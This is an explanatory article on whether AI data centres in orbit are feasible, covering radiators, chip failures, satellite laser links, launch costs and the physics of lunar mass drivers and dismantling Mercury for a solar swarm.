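With no air or water to carry heat away, a satellite must radiate all of it. A flat radiator with two faces gets rid of

P = 2εσT⁴ − absorbed heat

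for each square metre of panel, where ε is about 0.92 for white paint. Forethought calculates 633 W per square metre at 20 °C and 866 W at 40 °C. (The formula slightly understates the infrared light absorbed from the Earth, but correcting this lowers the results by less than a tenth.) At 40 °C, a gigawatt of computing needs about 1.2 square kilometres of radiator. It also needs roughly 5 square kilometres of solar panels like those on SpaceX's newest communication satellites, so the radiators are the smaller structure.

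The radiators' weight is less certain. The International Space Station's radiators shed about 13 W of heat per kilogram. Forethought expects thin carbon-fibre panels to shed 175 to 360 W per kilogram, but nobody has flown them at this scale. SpaceX's design has 110 square metres of radiator, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. To shed 120 to 150 kW, the radiator would have to run at roughly 50 to 70 °C. Forethought estimates that the coolant's practical maximum is 40 to 60 °C, so the design looks feasible but has little margin.

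SpaceX's figure of 100 kW per tonne is harder to match. It leaves 10 kg per kilowatt for the whole satellite, including the computers. Forethought's lightest solar array and radiators alone weigh about 11 kg for each kilowatt the array can still supply after five years. SpaceX may be counting the power of new panels in full sunlight.

#### Failed chips and stray particles

On Earth a technician replaces a dead chip within hours, but nobody will make repairs in orbit for the foreseeable future. The true failure rate in orbit is not yet known, but Forethought assumes that 9% of the chips fail each year, based on a large cluster run by Meta. At that rate, 62% (0.91⁵) would still work after five years. The power supply and radiators of the dead chips would go to waste, so Forethought adds 38% to the cost of launch and of everything except the chips.

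Google has tested how well its AI chips withstand radiation as part of Project Suncatcher, its plan for data centres in orbit. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, fired protons at a chip and its memory. The memory began to malfunction at nearly three times the dose expected over five years, but there were no permanent chip failures even at twenty times the expected dose.

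Silent errors, which go undetected, are more of a problem. The tests produced about one for every 17 rad of radiation, and a shielded chip in this orbit would receive about 150 rad a year, so it would make roughly nine such errors a year. That rate hardly matters for a chip that answers users' questions. But 10,000 chips training one model would make about ten errors an hour, and an error during training can spread through the model. Google's researchers say the effect on training needs further study.

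#### Data links

Training also needs very fast connections. The Suncatcher design requires about 10 terabits a second between satellites, at least a hundred times what commercial satellite lasers carry. A laser beam spreads out as it travels, so the power reaching the receiver falls with the square of the distance. Over 5,000 km, a 5 W beam delivers at most 1.6 millionths of a watt, whereas the fast equipment in data centres on the ground needs about 240 millionths.

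Google's answer is to fly the satellites very close together. In its example, 81 satellites stay within a kilometre of a central one, with neighbouring satellites 100 to 200 metres apart. They all take the same time to orbit, so the cluster needs only small corrections to stay together. The team has sent 800 gigabits a second each way through the air on a laboratory bench, but has not yet tried this between satellites.

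The American start-up Starcloud launched a 60 kg test satellite with one H100 chip in 2025. Its larger design would avoid long laser links by docking modules of about 40 MW to a central spine. Nobody has assembled anything like that in space, and Forethought found the company's cost estimates too optimistic. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a third approach on a smaller scale, a single satellite made of panels that each combine solar cells, chips and a radiator, with half a metre of copper connecting neighbouring panels. Until one of these designs works at scale, orbital data centres will probably be more useful for running models than for training them.

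### The price of a launch

Forethought compared the five-year cost of a gigawatt of computing in six cases. Each case includes $25.6 billion for the computing hardware, which costs the same in orbit as on the ground.

| Case | Cost over five years ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Earth, grid power | 37.6 |
| Earth, solar and batteries | 42.5 |
| Earth, solar with gas backup | 36.8 |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | 48.2 |
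| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | 35.0 |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | 30.3 |

Data centres in orbit become competitive with those on Earth at launch prices of about $100 per kg, compared with roughly $1,500 today. The two cheaper orbital cases also assume hardware that is 17% and 54% lighter, so cheap launches alone would not be enough. At $250 per kg, solar power in orbit costs about the same as reliable off-grid power on Earth, but the whole data centre is still much more expensive than one on Earth.

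The possible saving is also limited. Even if panels, radiators and launches were free, the chips would still cost $25.6 billion, only 30% less than the cheapest option on Earth. A company with access to cheap power on the ground would have little reason to leave Earth, though it would have a much better reason if it could not get power there at any reasonable price.

The launch price depends almost entirely on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. Forethought estimates that its booster costs $60 million to build and its upper stage $30 million. If each flew ten times and operations added $5 million per flight, a flight would cost 6 + 3 + 5 = $14 million, or $93 per kg with 150 tonnes on board. By May 2026 SpaceX had reused a booster but had neither caught nor reused an upper stage. *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that the company has since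 caught a returning Starship at its launch tower, although the booster had exploded the day before.

If development stays on track, Forethought expects orbital data centres to become competitive within three to five years. It thinks they are unlikely to hold a meaningful share of the world's computing capacity before 2030, but could account for much or even most of the new capacity built during the 2030s. This forecast assumes AI does not transform the economy first.

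Google's researchers offer a more cautious estimate. SpaceX's price per kilogram has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total mass launched. Starting from $1,800 per kg and 400 tonnes, the price after launching M tonnes would be

1,800 × (M / 400)^(−0.32)

On this curve, the price reaches $200 per kg after about 370,000 tonnes have been launched, or 1,800 Starship flights, which the researchers think could happen by about 2035. By Forethought's figures, that is still too expensive. Reaching $100 would take about 3.2 million tonnes in total. The satellites could supply most of that tonnage, but only if someone paid to launch them before the price had fallen.

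The two forecasts differ mainly in method. The learning curve extrapolates from SpaceX's record, while Forethought adds up the costs of a vehicle that does not yet work as planned. Agüera y Arcas and his colleagues also added up costs this way and estimated that SpaceX would spend about $60 per kg if each part flew ten times, so the cautious date is not a prediction that Starship will fail.

SpaceX said in its stock market listing documents that it expects to begin deploying these satellites as early as 2028 (CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*). But it has warned investors that orbital computing is unproven and may never be commercially viable (Satellite Today's *Daily News Feed*, 2026).

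Permits also limit launches. Current approvals allow 145 Starship flights a year, enough to launch about half a gigawatt of computing by Forethought's estimate. If the satellites last five years, the fleet would stop growing at about 2.5 GW. In Forethought's fastest scenario, SpaceX makes more than 10,000 flights in 2028 and has up to 100 GW in orbit by the end of 2030. That would take over 30 GW of AI servers a year, more than the world's memory factories can support through 2027, so chip supply would probably limit this scenario even if the rockets were ready.

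### The area and weight of a millionth of the Sun

Low orbits could hold far more than Starmind. Google's researchers think terawatts of computing would fit in the dawn–dusk band. But a millionth of the Sun's output is 380 million terawatts, and collecting that much would take a structure much larger than the Earth.

At the Earth's distance from the Sun, each square metre receives about 1,360 W. Capturing 3.8 × 10²⁰ W of sunlight there would take 2.8 × 10¹⁷ square metres, about 550 times the Earth's surface area. Panels that convert a fifth of the light into electricity would need five times that area to supply the computers with the full 3.8 × 10²⁰ W.

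| Goal | Collector area (Earth surfaces) | Radiator area (Earth surfaces) |
|---|---|---|
| Capture a millionth of the Sun's light | 550 | 150 |
| Supply a millionth of the Sun's output as electricity | 2,700 | 740 |

The radiators here run at 40 °C, edge-on to the Sun. The solar panels radiate their own losses.

The difference between the rows affects Musk's claim in June. On Sharma's assumptions, a millionth of the Sun's output would run 4.7 million times as many brain-equivalents as there are people if all of it reached the computers. Panels that captured a millionth of the light at 20% efficiency would run about 940,000 times as many, slightly below Musk's "million times".

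Even the smaller structure is too heavy to launch from Earth. With Forethought's lightest panels and radiators, it would weigh about 5 × 10¹⁴ tonnes without any computers. Universe Today reported that Musk has written of a Starship taking off every hour with 200 tonnes. At that rate, lifting the structure would take nearly 300 million years. The material would have to come from somewhere with weaker gravity, and the factories would have to be there too.

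### Factories on the Moon

Lunar soil is rich in silicon and aluminium, which solar cells and radiators need, and the Moon has no air to slow a launch. In a memo of 2 February, Musk suggested making AI satellites there and launching 500 to 1,000 terawatts of them into deep space each year with a mass driver. He is reviving an idea that the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed in 1974, as David recalls in *Elon Musk wants to put a satellite catapult on the moon*.

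Launching from the Moon takes little energy. Lunar escape speed is 2.4 km per second, so each kilogram needs about 2.8 million joules to escape. A satellite that produces 100 W per kilogram would generate that much energy in eight hours.

The length of the track depends on how much acceleration the satellite can survive. To reach a speed v at an acceleration a, the track must have a length of

L = v² / 2a

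Thubron, in *Elon Musk wants to launch AI satellites from the Moon*, says that satellites would have to withstand at least 10,000 g, or 10,000 times Earth's gravity. That figure applies only to a launch track about 29 metres long. At 10 g, which would put much less stress on folded solar panels, the track would be 29 km long. O'Neill's group worked on shorter machines, but they wanted to throw baseball-sized lumps of ore rather than finished satellites.

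The larger problem is the quantity of material. At SpaceX's figure of 100 kW per tonne, a petawatt of satellites would weigh 10 billion tonnes, roughly five times the world's annual steel production. O'Neill and his colleagues thought their launcher could be scaled up to deliver 600,000 tons a year. Musk's rate of a petawatt a year would require some 17,000 launchers of that capacity, supplied by an industry larger than any on Earth.

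Adding a petawatt of satellite capacity each year would never reach a millionth of the Sun's output if the satellites wore out as quickly as Starlink's. With a five-year life, their total power would level off at five petawatts, and the target is 76,000 times larger. To reach it, the satellites would have to last far longer, or the factories would have to keep multiplying.

Musk has said SpaceX could build a "self-growing city" on the Moon in less than ten years, according to The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania*. He presented the satellite factories to investors in August, as Kovac reported in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*. When he described the plan to staff in February, he gave no costs, timetable or engineering plan, Thubron notes. The closest SpaceX has come to a first step is bidding for a share of $10 billion in NASA contracts for a lunar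 base, which Osmonbekov covered in *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (2026).

### Taking Mercury apart

Capturing all of the Sun's light at the Earth's distance would take 2.8 × 10²³ square metres of solar panels. At 1.2 kg per square metre, this swarm of panels would weigh about 3.3 × 10²³ kg, roughly the mass of Mercury. A swarm closer to the Sun would be lighter but hotter.

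In 2013, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg described how a civilisation might take Mercury apart to collect the Sun's energy, then use that energy to launch self-copying probes to other galaxies. According to Epoch AI, they combined a 1980s probe design with a procedure for dismantling planets, and argued that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe.

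The energy needed to dismantle the planet is easy to estimate. For a uniform sphere of mass M and radius R, moving all the material out of its own gravity takes

U = 3GM² / 5R

where G is the gravitational constant. For Mercury this comes to 1.8 × 10³⁰ J. It would take all the electricity the world now generates for 16 billion years, but the Sun gives off that much in less than 80 minutes.

Builders would not have the Sun's full output at the start, so they would have to use the first collectors to power the production of more. Sunlight at Mercury's distance is nearly seven times as strong as at Earth's. If its cells tolerated the heat, a square metre of panel with 20% efficiency could generate the energy to lift its own weight off Mercury in under two hours. Mining and manufacturing would also take energy, but energy is unlikely to limit the speed of construction, which depends on how quickly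 machines can turn rock into working panels and more machines.

If the builders begin with one square kilometre of collectors at the Earth's distance from the Sun, they must double the area 38 times to capture a millionth of the Sun's light and another 20 times to capture all of it. The table applies three doubling times from the study of energy on Earth.

| Doubling time | Years to a millionth of the Sun | Years to the whole Sun |
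|---|---|---|
| 16 days (Binder's short-lived solar system) | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 1.4 years (automated economy with today's solar panels) | 53 | 81 |
| 18 years (fastest doubling of world energy use on record) | 680 | 1,040 |

To finish within thirty years, the builders would have to double the swarm about every six months from the beginning. Nobody has yet made a solar panel from local rock in space, so no estimate of the doubling time is based on experience there. The first square kilometre could also take decades, because it requires a factory that can reproduce nearly all of its own parts on an airless world. If the factory needed chips or a scarce element from Earth, those imports would soon limit how fast the swarm could grow.

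### Estimating how hard it would be

In July 2026 Epoch AI called for more "exploratory engineering", which means designing a future technology in enough detail to check it against known physics. Armstrong and Sandberg did this for a swarm and its probes, but Epoch also wants such studies to specify what sort of AI would do the work. The only public example it gives of a study that does so is Binder's, on a solar power system. A comparable study of Mercury would state how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control, then vary these assumptions to see how the completion date changes.

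Epoch argues that such studies can be useful even though the future is uncertain, and it cites two successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel, 41 years before any rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke proposed relaying radio and telephone signals through three satellites above the equator about 19 years before anyone did it. Epoch concedes that it picked these examples to make its point and that the failures might look much worse. It also says that showing a plausible way to build something is easier than predicting when it will exist.

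That distinction weakens the comparison with Tsiolkovsky. He needed only to show that a certain speed was possible, which he could do using one equation and the properties of a few fuels. The date of a Dyson swarm depends on the doubling time of a factory that nobody has designed, and the table shows how much that time affects the date. A study could still narrow the range by listing the parts such a factory would need and estimating how long each would take to make from Mercury's rock.

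O'Neill's mass driver, a track for throwing material off the Moon, is a less encouraging precedent. His group worked out the physics and built prototypes in the 1970s, and later versions suggested that a track only 160 metres long could do the job, but there is still no lunar industry that would need one.
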